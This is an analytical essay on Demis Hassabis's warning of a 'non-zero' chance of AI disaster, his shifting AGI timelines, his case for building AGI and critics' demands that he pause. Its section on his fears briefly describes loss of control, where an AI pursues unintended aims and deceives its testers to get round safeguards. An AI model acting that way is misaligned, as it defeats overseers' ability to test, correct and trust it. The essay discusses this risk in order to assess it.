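# Demis Hassabis on a "non-zero" chance of disaster: building AGI while warning of it

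## What Hassabis said, and his part in building AGI

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He has spent his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a machine with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He also thinks AGI could end in catastrophe, and in a December 2025 interview he called the odds of that "non-zero". He was chief executive of Google DeepMind, which he counts among the three or four leading laboratories in the field, until 5 August 2026.

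It is not obvious how Hassabis's warning fits with his work on AGI. Some critics think the warning obliges him to stop, while others think he warns too much. Both groups are interpreting a very short remark, so its context matters, as does how close he thinks AGI is.

### DeepMind and its founder

Hassabis comes from London and was a chess prodigy. At 17 he turned down a job at a games company, reportedly worth a million dollars, to go to university, according to the video journalist Cleo Abram, who interviewed him for *Huge Conversations* in April 2026. He later took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, in 2023, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026).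 Google put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit to accelerate its push toward AGI, Fortune (2023) reported.

The founders' plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The best evidence so far for the second half of that plan is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had worked on the problem for 50 years. Finding one shape with X-rays could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. DeepMind ran AlphaFold on nearly every protein known to science, about 200 million, and put the results in a free database. Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize for this work. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that DeepMind spun off in 2021.

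Hassabis has also built general-purpose systems, the kind his warnings concern. Unlike AlphaFold, which does only one job, they raise fears of AI escaping human control. After the 2023 merger, his unit became responsible for Gemini, Google's family of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). In April 2026 he told Harry Stebbings, an investor who hosts an interview show, that Google had been spreading its computing power over two or three rival models. He said the merged unit pooled that power to build the biggest model it could, and worked "almost like a startup to get back to the frontier".

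In the same conversation, Hassabis credited Google's laboratories with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. The estimate comes from a founder of one of those laboratories, and there is no agreed way to count breakthroughs. But one of his examples is hard to dispute. Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design that underlies today's chatbots. Hassabis is therefore warning about a technology that his own colleagues did a great deal to create.

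### What he means by AGI, and what he fears

AGI has no settled definition, and companies have reasons to stretch the term. Hassabis has used a demanding definition for years. He told Stebbings that AGI is "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as the standard because the brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible.

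By this standard, a model that answers doctoral-level questions can still fall short. Hassabis calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they do remarkable things when a question is phrased one way and fail at something elementary when it is phrased another way. In April 2026 he listed what he saw as their shortcomings: they do not keep learning after training, their memory is crude and mostly amounts to putting everything into one very long input, they plan poorly over long periods, and they are inconsistent. He also expects a true AGI to invent things. So when he says that AGI is a few years off, he is predicting more than someone who would count a very good office assistant as AGI.

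Hassabis's fears about AI fall into two categories. He ranked both above job losses in a CNN interview in June 2025, which Eadicicco and Stewart reported in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. He repeated them to Stebbings ten months later.

One risk Hassabis warns about is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm. He argues that someone could repurpose any system powerful enough to advance science and medicine. His most concrete example is a cyberattack on energy or water supplies.

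The other is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Hassabis presents it as a technical problem that grows as systems become "agentic", or able to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In his view, deception would make the problem much worse, because a system that can deceive its testers can get around the other safeguards. In April 2026 he said this was a worry about systems a year or two away, not those that existed then.

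### Where the word "non-zero" comes from

People who work on AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Two people can give the same figure and hold very different views of the risk, because the term has no fixed definition. "Doom" can mean human extinction or any disaster on a civilisational scale, and the period can be the next ten years or the next hundred. Some people also assume that AGI arrives, while others factor in the chance that it never does.

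Hassabis discussed the chance of disaster on 4 December 2025, on stage with Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news company Axios, at its AI+ summit in San Francisco. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) covered his warning about "catastrophic outcomes" and his remark that attacks on infrastructure were "probably almost already happening now". It left out the word "non-zero", which comes from other accounts of the same conversation. Those accounts differ slightly on what the word referred to.

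TeamDay's written summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, reports "non-zero" as Hassabis's p(doom), meaning the chance of catastrophe from AI in general. He dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows", and added that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that". *‘Catastrophic outcomes’ could accompany rise of advanced AI* (2025), by the Russian broadcaster RT, applies "It's non-zero" more narrowly, to the possibility that advanced systems could "jump the guardrail". That covers loss of control but not the added risk of misuse. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a question about doom is usually about machines that nobody can stop, but anyone who quotes the remark as a verdict on all the dangers of AI is relying on the broader reading.

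Taken literally, "non-zero" rules out only a probability of 0. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million can truthfully call it non-zero, and so can someone who puts it at one in two. The remark is therefore not evidence that Hassabis thinks disaster is either likely or remote. He did commit himself to the view that the risk is real enough to deserve serious money and attention.

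He has been plainer about how bad the outcome could be. Stebbings asked him about a saying, which Stebbings attributed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, that humanity must get AI right because it might not get another chance. "I do think that's right," Hassabis answered, and said that those were the stakes. This is a stronger statement than "non-zero", though less famous. He was agreeing that the makers of AI might not be able to learn from accidents, as the makers of most technologies can.

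A longer phrase, "non-zero probability of disaster", is also attributed to him. The French technology site Developpez.com used it in a headline in April 2026 and again that September, in *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), where it reads "Probabilité non nulle de désastre". Accounts of the San Francisco interview give "non-zero" as his own word, but "désastre" is a natural French translation of the "doom" in p(doom), so the full phrase is safer to treat as a paraphrase than as a quotation.

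### How the warnings changed during 2026

Over the following months Hassabis spoke of the danger more often and in stronger terms. At Google's developer conference in May 2026 he said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines irreversibly overtake human beings. A few days later at Stanford University, he said the next decade left humanity "little margin for error", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). In an account of the same talk by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster, which would pack a century of upheaval into about a decade.

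Some of this wording was deliberate. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported that, after the developer conference, Hassabis told the outlet he had picked terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. This is a reason not to read too much into his more dramatic phrases, but it also suggests that he thinks his listeners underrate the danger, which he would hardly try to correct if he believed it negligible. He used "non-zero", his least dramatic term for the risk, before this campaign began.

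In July Hassabis published an essay calling for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October he warned that AI agents could cause serious incidents within one or two years if companies and governments did not strengthen their safety measures, according to AFP's *Agentes de IA podrían causar "incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026). In April he had spoken of the control problem as one for the future, but he now described recent incidents as "early warning shots", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, complained at the same event that hacking and "rogue AI" were undermining trust in the technology.

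### How soon he expects AGI

His forecasts also changed. When he and Legg started DeepMind in 2010, they extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AGI would take about 20 years, arriving around 2030.

Fifteen years later, Hassabis was less exact. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI could reach human-level intelligence in five to ten years. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) took its headline from that range. Later that year, in WIRED's *The Big Interview*, he put the chance of AGI in the next five to ten years at perhaps 50%. In December he gave Axios the same range. He told Axios that existing methods needed to be scaled up, and guessed that the field also needed one or two breakthroughs as large as the transformer or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go.

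In April 2026 he told Stebbings there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. Asked whether it was now closer than he had thought, he replied "Not really", and said that the 2010 prediction was pretty much on track. But in December he had suspected that one or two further breakthroughs would be necessary, and he now put the chance that any would be at about even. If existing methods might be enough, the later part of the old range, from about 2032 to 2035, becomes harder to defend. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but that 2029 was possible, explaining that he had grown more confident in the industry's technical path and that useful AI agents were "really happening now". At Stanford the same month he said three to five years, give or take one.

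Hassabis gave his shortest forecast in October 2026, in an interview with Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal*. "It's soon," he said, as quoted in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He now expected AGI in two to three years and was still moving the date closer, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That means 2028 or 2029, the years given in 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

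Between December 2025 and October 2026, the early end of his forecast moved from 2030 to 2028 and the late end from 2035 to 2029. Most of the change comes from his ruling out the slow scenarios. The October forecast is also the first of these to put AGI clearly ahead of the schedule he and Legg drew up in 2010. None of this shows that he is right about the date, and since he admits to choosing provocative words, he may be understating the time left. But the new forecast changes what he must do about the "non-zero" risk. In December 2025 he described it as possibly a decade away, but by his later estimate the industry has only until 2028 or 2029 to deal with it.

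### The change of role in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a colleague of more than 13 years who had been the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu oversees the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Some news outlets, including 澎湃新闻, kept calling Hassabis chief executive into the autumn.

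Hassabis told staff he was stepping down as CEO because AGI felt "close at hand" and getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture" and to influence what was coming as best he could. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis) contains both his message and Pichai's. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, noted that the announcement came at a difficult time for Google, with its next flagship model late and several senior researchers gone. They included John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and left for Google's rival Anthropic. Neither Hassabis nor Pichai linked these troubles to the change. Hassabis's stated reason fits what he had been doing since the spring, and Pichai said he was already spending much of his time on matters outside the company.

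Hassabis told staff that he would keep advising Kavukcuoglu and the laboratory's other leaders, so it would be wrong to see him as walking away from AGI on grounds of conscience. He praised the progress of the coming Gemini 4 model and wrote that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". Pichai also told employees that "we have to accelerate all this work" in the message that gave Hassabis his new task of shaping the future of AGI.

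His authority did change. Until August, Hassabis ran the organisation that built Gemini and could have tried to slow it down himself, though he too had superiors at Alphabet. Since then he has had to persuade Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. He also gained a new platform for his warnings on 16 September, when Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, an internal think tank that studies how society should prepare for AGI.

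## Hassabis's case for building what he warns about

Hassabis has given his reasons for building AGI in interviews over several years and in Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, published in March 2026. Mallaby, a journalist, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that he lost count of his conversations with Hassabis after thirty hours. Together, Hassabis's remarks form an argument with six premises, some of which he has stated more openly than others.

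### The argument, step by step

1. AGI could bring very large benefits in medicine, energy and science. At the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he had spent his whole career on AI because it should be "the ultimate tool for science", according to the World Economic Forum. In April he told Cleo Abram that within 50 years AI could help to crack fusion power and cure terrible diseases, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed. This is a factual forecast. Whether such benefits are worth some risk of catastrophe is a value judgement.

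2. Someone will build AGI whether or not he takes part. Hassabis described the field to Abram as a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into", with rivalry between the United States and China on top. In another Davos interview he put the best Chinese companies only about six months behind the frontier, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). This premise is factual. It is the basis of the replaceability argument, which holds that abstaining achieves nothing because someone else would do the same thing anyway.

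3. Who builds AGI, and how, affects the risk. The more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He also wants people outside Silicon Valley to have a hand in it. AI's makers "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S.", he told a London audience in April 2026, as Ahmed reported in *Forget the chatbot wars* (2026). The effect of racing on safety is a factual matter, but whose outlook AI should reflect is a question of values.

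4. A laboratory at the front can set norms and do safety research that an outsider cannot. Hassabis is least explicit about this premise. In February 2026 he told Fortune he hoped that DeepMind and Google could "be a role model", but he was talking about the good that AI can do. He came closer with Abram, when he said that nobody fully understands a system until millions of people have tried it, however good the in-house tests are. Only a company with an advanced model and a large public can learn in that way. The premise is factual, though his example is also an argument for releasing systems before their makers fully understand them.

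5. Researchers can solve the technical risks if they have enough time and take enough care. At Davos Hassabis called this "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". It is a factual forecast with a condition attached, and in the same answer he said that the field might not get the time.

6. If Google stopped alone, it would lose influence and gain no safety. Hassabis said at Davos that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). This is a factual claim. It follows if rivals would carry on regardless and if a place at the front brings real influence.

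Hassabis concludes that he should stay at the front of AI development, build AGI as responsibly as competition allows, and press everyone to slow down together. He told Abram that he was a scientist first but also a "pragmatic engineer" who had to "deal with the world as we find it".

On this reasoning, he warns because only coordination can slow the race, and he builds because governments and rivals listen to people who build. They have given him a hearing. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2023 Hassabis suggested to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, the AI safety summit held at Bletchley Park. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in 2026 he spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials on a proposed watchdog. But being heard has not always brought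 results, and Mallaby said that the Bletchley summit produced nothing concrete.

Someone could accept every factual premise and still reject the conclusion. The argument assumes that Hassabis should be judged by how much his choices change the outcome. But some people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, even if someone else would build it anyway.

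The premises are also in tension, because researchers need time to solve the technical risks and a strong competitor at the front of the race leaves everyone else with less of it. The argument therefore works only if Google's care does more good than the speed it adds to the race does harm.

### The slower path he wanted

Hassabis told *The Guardian* in 2025 that he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Abram reminded him of this in April 2026, then described how his job had changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said it had felt that way from the inside too.

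Hassabis's ideal was something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together. The best scientists would have collaborated on the last stages of building AGI and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might have taken "maybe a decade or even two decades longer". Meanwhile, narrow systems like AlphaFold, each built for one purpose, could have supplied cures for cancer, new materials and new sources of energy.

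If narrow systems could have delivered many of the benefits, the promise of cures and clean energy is a reason to build some kinds of AI, and perhaps AGI eventually, but not to build AGI quickly. Hassabis himself justifies the hurry by pointing to the behaviour of everyone else.

He had hoped for a single careful project since DeepMind's early years. He planned to manage the risks by getting the best AI developers onto one team, an idea sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 ended that hope. Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and heard its plans, and Mallaby writes that they used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. A single team would have had no one to race against, but it would have had enormous power, and would-be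 rivals would have had to trust it.

Google could have started the chatbot race itself. It had working prototypes in 2022 but held them back because it feared that false answers would damage its reputation for reliable information, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of errors than Google had assumed. He told Abram that developers were so aware of their systems' flaws that they did not realise people would find uses for them anyway. Even OpenAI, he said, regarded ChatGPT as a kind of research experiment. Because Google was protecting its reputation, its caution in 2022 is weak evidence of how it would handle a catastrophic risk.

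After ChatGPT took off, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war," and said OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front lawn. Once Google had merged its two AI laboratories, he introduced "strike teams", a method DeepMind had borrowed from video-game development. A strike team suspends open-ended research, and everyone works on one shared codebase towards a fixed goal. By Mallaby's account, Gemini was outranking OpenAI's models within two and a half years.

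Hassabis has also told Mallaby several times that Gemini is no longer a distraction from AGI research, because building the next model is now how the science advances. This makes it hard to see him as a scientist forced by commercial pressure to leave his real work. He regrets the race, but he thinks it is leading toward AGI, which has always been his goal.

Hassabis also sees some good in the race. He told Abram that it speeds up progress and lets the public use systems perhaps three to six months behind those in the laboratories. He thinks it is better for society to experience AI gradually than to face AGI as a sudden shock. Gradual exposure hardly depends on a race, though, since a single careful project could also have released its systems in stages.

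### What he has said about a pause

Hassabis has opposed some pauses and supported others. In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on AI development. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would have stopped, that China would have had to join in, and that it was unclear who would have monitored the pause.

He also thought a long pause could make matters worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so by the end a lone programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre. The present race at least has only a few leading competitors, who know one another. This objection is stronger than the claim that stopping alone is useless, but a moratorium that also limited computing power would avoid much of the problem.

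At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and let society adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too.

"I think so," Hassabis replied. He said he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate as AGI came near and take the final steps "in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, social scientists and economists involved. But he said a pause would need international collaboration, which was "a little bit tricky at the moment". "It's no use unless the whole world agrees," he said, at least on some minimum standards.

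Advocates of AI safety applauded the answer. Robert Wright, whose newsletter is reproduced on New Savanna, called it "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. Wright has a point, since Hassabis gave up nothing by saying yes. Chang had asked only about companies, but Hassabis made his support depend on countries agreeing too, which is much harder to achieve. He did not say how many would have to join.

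Hassabis discussed the pace of AI again at Davos, on stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would require some coordination. At the end, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer. "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world," Hassabis said. She told the two men that they could do something about it.

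Amodei had already said he thought they could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work that out.

Hassabis has also welcomed unplanned delays. In January, when shortages of memory chips were holding the field back, he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". He became more definite in July, when he proposed a standards body that could slow the industry if needed, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Hassabis wrote that the details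 needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By then he no longer ran Google DeepMind, so his support did not commit the company to anything.

### Cautious optimism

Hassabis calls himself a cautious optimist. He told Mallaby that he suspected the risk was significant but thought things would go well if there was time to do the work properly. At Davos he said he was "a big believer in human ingenuity".

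Most of Hassabis's argument does not depend on his optimism. A pessimist who was certain that somebody would build AGI might be even more eager to have a careful laboratory in the lead. Optimism matters mainly to the claim that researchers can solve the technical risks. Hassabis based his on the decades he has lived with AI and thought about it. That experience is relevant, but nobody has yet had to control a system as capable as the AGI he describes.

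Hassabis has warned about AI despite his optimism. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Mallaby that he would have liked another sentence about the benefits, but that he signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He also told Mallaby that the chance of catastrophe was "nonzero".

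### What drives him

Curiosity is probably Hassabis's oldest motive. Physics was his favourite subject at school, but he came to think that even the best scientists needed a better tool for the biggest questions, such as what time and consciousness are. He told an audience at Stanford Graduate School of Business that building AI was his "expression of that mission", and he has pursued it for more than 30 years.

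In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk brought up a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Alluding to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Hinton had said that the thrill of discovery is impossible to resist, even for people who fear what will come of it. Earlier in the conversation, Mallaby had described AI's leaders as a magnified version of everyone else, because people in general are both excited and scared by technology. He argued that people would still be living in caves if they had never accepted the risk. But someone who tries out a new tool usually bears much of the risk personally, whereas the heads of AI laboratories are taking a risk on behalf of everyone.

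At an event in London in April 2026, Hassabis called himself "a bit of an extreme person". He had reasoned that doing one's best must mean working to "complete exhaustion, just prior to near-death", Fortune (2026) reported. He has told Mallaby that he fantasises about retreating to pure research at an institute like the one in Princeton. Yet he clearly enjoys the competition, and Mallaby suspects that Hassabis does not know whether he would choose research or competition, according to TBPN Digest.

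He also has a sense of mission, which The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?* compares to *Ender's Game*, Orson Scott Card's novel about a gifted boy whom adults train to save humanity. At the London event, Hassabis spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" was much more important than the commercial race. That belief may make him more careful, but it may also make it hard for him to imagine leaving the job to anyone else.

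Mallaby is convinced that Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely", and traces this partly to a religious upbringing. As evidence, he told a story about Hassabis listening politely while a publisher with no technical training lectured him on how to develop AI, but this shows good manners more than a commitment to safety. Mallaby gave better evidence when he described to Mounk how DeepMind spent years trying to bind Google to outside oversight. Hassabis was more critical of himself, telling Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward.

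Mallaby is a sympathetic biographer. He told Mounk that Hassabis was by far the most "reassuring figure in the field". But he also interviewed about a hundred other people, including some at rival companies, and he let Hassabis comment on the text without promising to change it.

Mallaby's own judgement is tentative. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that people could condemn Hassabis for a "hypocritical contradiction". But he did not think the world would be any safer if Hassabis left for a professorship at Princeton, so he allowed that "staying at the table" might be defensible.

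In the same answer, however, Mallaby said that the head of an AI lab can do little to make AI safe, because one or two safe labs don't help much if the other eight are unsafe. If so, Hassabis would achieve little by quitting, but he may not achieve much by staying either, and his argument depends on his leading position making a difference.

Hassabis's mixed motives are a reason to test his argument, though they don't make it wrong. Someone who loves the work and hates to lose would find it convenient to believe that stopping is useless.

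Four premises of Hassabis's case matter most. The first is how large the risk is, since a tiny danger would need little justification and a large one might outweigh any benefit. The second is whether Google could slow its rivals by slowing down itself, because if it could, Hassabis would lose his main reason for carrying on. The third is how well Google DeepMind's safeguards work, since a careless laboratory in the lead would speed up development without making it safer. The fourth is whether companies and governments can reach an agreement, because the pause he says he would support will not happen without one.

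## The case that his warning obliges him to stop

Some of Hassabis's critics argue that a person who thinks his own work might cause a catastrophe should stop doing it. They raise this objection before getting to the factual disputes about rivals and safeguards. Others would accept his slowing down, or saying plainly in public that he wants somebody to stop him. The people who protested outside his London offices in 2025 and 2026 mainly wanted the public statement.

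### The protests at DeepMind

The campaign group PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI research until people know how to build powerful AI safely. In the summer of 2025, its members staged a mock trial outside DeepMind. They accused Google of breaking a promise about safety testing, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), but some had larger fears. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quotes Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, as saying that AI would turn out "bad as in kill you and your kids".

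That September, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began one outside DeepMind, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to promise publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if its main rivals agreed to stop too. His full statement is in a post by Remmelt (2025), *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Sheremet pointed out in his own statement that Hassabis had signed the 2023 warning about extinction.

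Trazzi fainted after about a week and ended his hunger strike on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). DeepMind did not immediately respond to journalists' questions about the strike, Particle News reported.

Hassabis gave something like an answer four months later, when he told Emily Chang at Davos that he thought he would advocate a joint pause. About two weeks earlier, Trazzi had released a short documentary about the strike, which he announced in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026). In a later project report, *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, he called Hassabis's reply the film's main impact. His evidence is that friends at DeepMind wrote to him about the film. He assumes that staff watched it and put pressure on Hassabis, or that the film prompted Chang's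 question. Either is possible, but Hassabis had talked for years about researchers finishing AGI together, so he might well have given the same answer without the film.

The reply also fell slightly short of what Trazzi had asked for. Hassabis said what he would advocate, which does not commit DeepMind to doing it. PauseAI still counted the reply as a win. It had been asking laboratory heads to support a "pause in principle", meaning a pause on the condition that every other player stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked. When PauseAI invited people to march through London in February 2026, it wrote "So one down, two to go!", with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic still to be persuaded.

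More than 300 people came, according to PauseAI (2026). Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak at about 300, compared with only a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Outside DeepMind, PauseAI's global chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people worried about safety, jobs, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down. In July, marchers in San Francisco put the same conditional demand to the head of every major laboratory. The writer Robin Sloan explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined them because he admired the demand's "elegance".

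The demand is clever because it accepts Hassabis's claim that stopping alone would be useless. If every laboratory head made the promise, none could keep blaming the others. But because it doesn't require him to stop alone, Hassabis can agree to it and carry on as before. The demand has also been weaker since August 2026, because only Kavukcuoglu or Pichai could now make that promise for Google.

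### Risk without consent

Reichstadter also wanted Dario Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives, a question that a conditional promise does not answer. He told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk", along with the lives of his children and everyone else. The question also applies to Hassabis, who signed the same statement about extinction as Amodei.

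According to the argument from consent, Hassabis should not build AGI because he believes it could kill a great many people. Nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent or approval on their behalf through a fair public process, and no such process has taken place. The promise of cures and clean energy does not remove the need for consent, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would probably do her good. The need for consent also does not depend on what other laboratories do.

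Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, told PauseAI that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at between 10 and 50 percent. He said building it would be like "playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet". With one bullet in six chambers, the risk in Russian roulette is about 17 percent. Hassabis has never given a figure, but the argument does not depend on one that high, because few people would let a stranger expose them to even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shot.

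A review of Mallaby's biography in the Indian publication The Wire extended the complaint to whole countries, describing the Global South as an afterthought in a "civilisational gamble being conducted without its consent". Hassabis has said that people outside Silicon Valley should help to make AI, but basing a laboratory in London does little for someone in Lagos or Patna who would rather nobody took the risk.

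Defenders of AI research can reply that people impose risks on one another all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airliners fly over houses whose owners never agreed to it. If every risky activity required everyone's consent, almost nothing would be permissible. Delaying AGI would also affect people without their consent, including those dying of diseases it might cure.

That reply defeats the demand for unanimous consent, but it doesn't make building AGI comparable to driving. Drivers need licences and insurance, they obey speed limits that legislatures set, and most of the people they endanger also benefit from roads. If a driver hurts someone, an insurer can pay, but no one could compensate anybody for human extinction. Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to the complaint in a lawsuit that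 several nonprofit groups brought in November 2026.

Governments might give the consent that individuals cannot. They have heard the warnings and let the laboratories continue, which is a kind of permission, though mostly by default. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, complained in February 2026 that the government had passed no new law on AI safety and had not even held a consultation. Pull the Plug, which helped to organise that month's march, wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how AI develops. That would be closer to real consent, though a British assembly could hardly consent on behalf of people in India.

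Hassabis's ideal of consulting philosophers and economists about the final steps to AGI only partly meets the demand for consent, because it does not include asking the public. The consent argument is also stronger against those final steps than against his present work, since in April 2026 he said the worst dangers would come from systems a year or two away. It gives him a reason to seek public permission before then, and to stop short of AGI if he cannot get it.

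### Whether someone else's willingness is an excuse

Hassabis says that somebody will build AGI whatever he does. Even if he is right, that may not excuse him, since a getaway driver is still to blame if another driver wanted the job.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred villagers at lunch, each villager with a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took one villager's bowl, each would have harmed somebody. Instead, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed no one, yet all the villagers still go hungry. Glover answered that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm that people do together.

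The head of each leading AI laboratory can say that the race would go on without him. If that excuses all of them, nobody is responsible for a race that exists only because they are all in it. But the comparison with Glover's bandits, who each steal one bean from every villager, is imperfect. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps one more bean, whereas if Google stopped and its rivals took over its researchers and customers, the danger might not shrink at all. Glover treated cases in which someone else would step in as a separate problem, and he did not conclude that a person must always refuse.

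Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, had described such a case two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the research will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to a keener man who will push the work faster.

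If only results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams disagreed. He thought people bear a special responsibility for what they do themselves, different from their responsibility for what others do after they refuse. He also thought that under a morality that overlooks this, people have to treat their deepest convictions as just one more thing to count when adding up results.

George's colleague reasons much as Hassabis does when he says that a careful builder is better than a careless one. On Williams's view, Hassabis would be responsible for Gemini in a way he would not be for a Chinese model that overtook it after he quit. But George hates the weapons, so taking the job would go against his convictions, whereas Hassabis has wanted to build AI for most of his life, and quitting might go against his. Critics of Hassabis therefore have to rely on Williams's narrower claim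 that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, rather than on what he says about integrity.

The best answer to this is that one person's refusal to take part in something wrong can leave other people much worse off. If George's rival develops deadlier weapons, George's scruples don't help the victims. And if Hassabis lowers the chance of extinction by staying, quitting would protect his conscience but put everyone else at greater risk.

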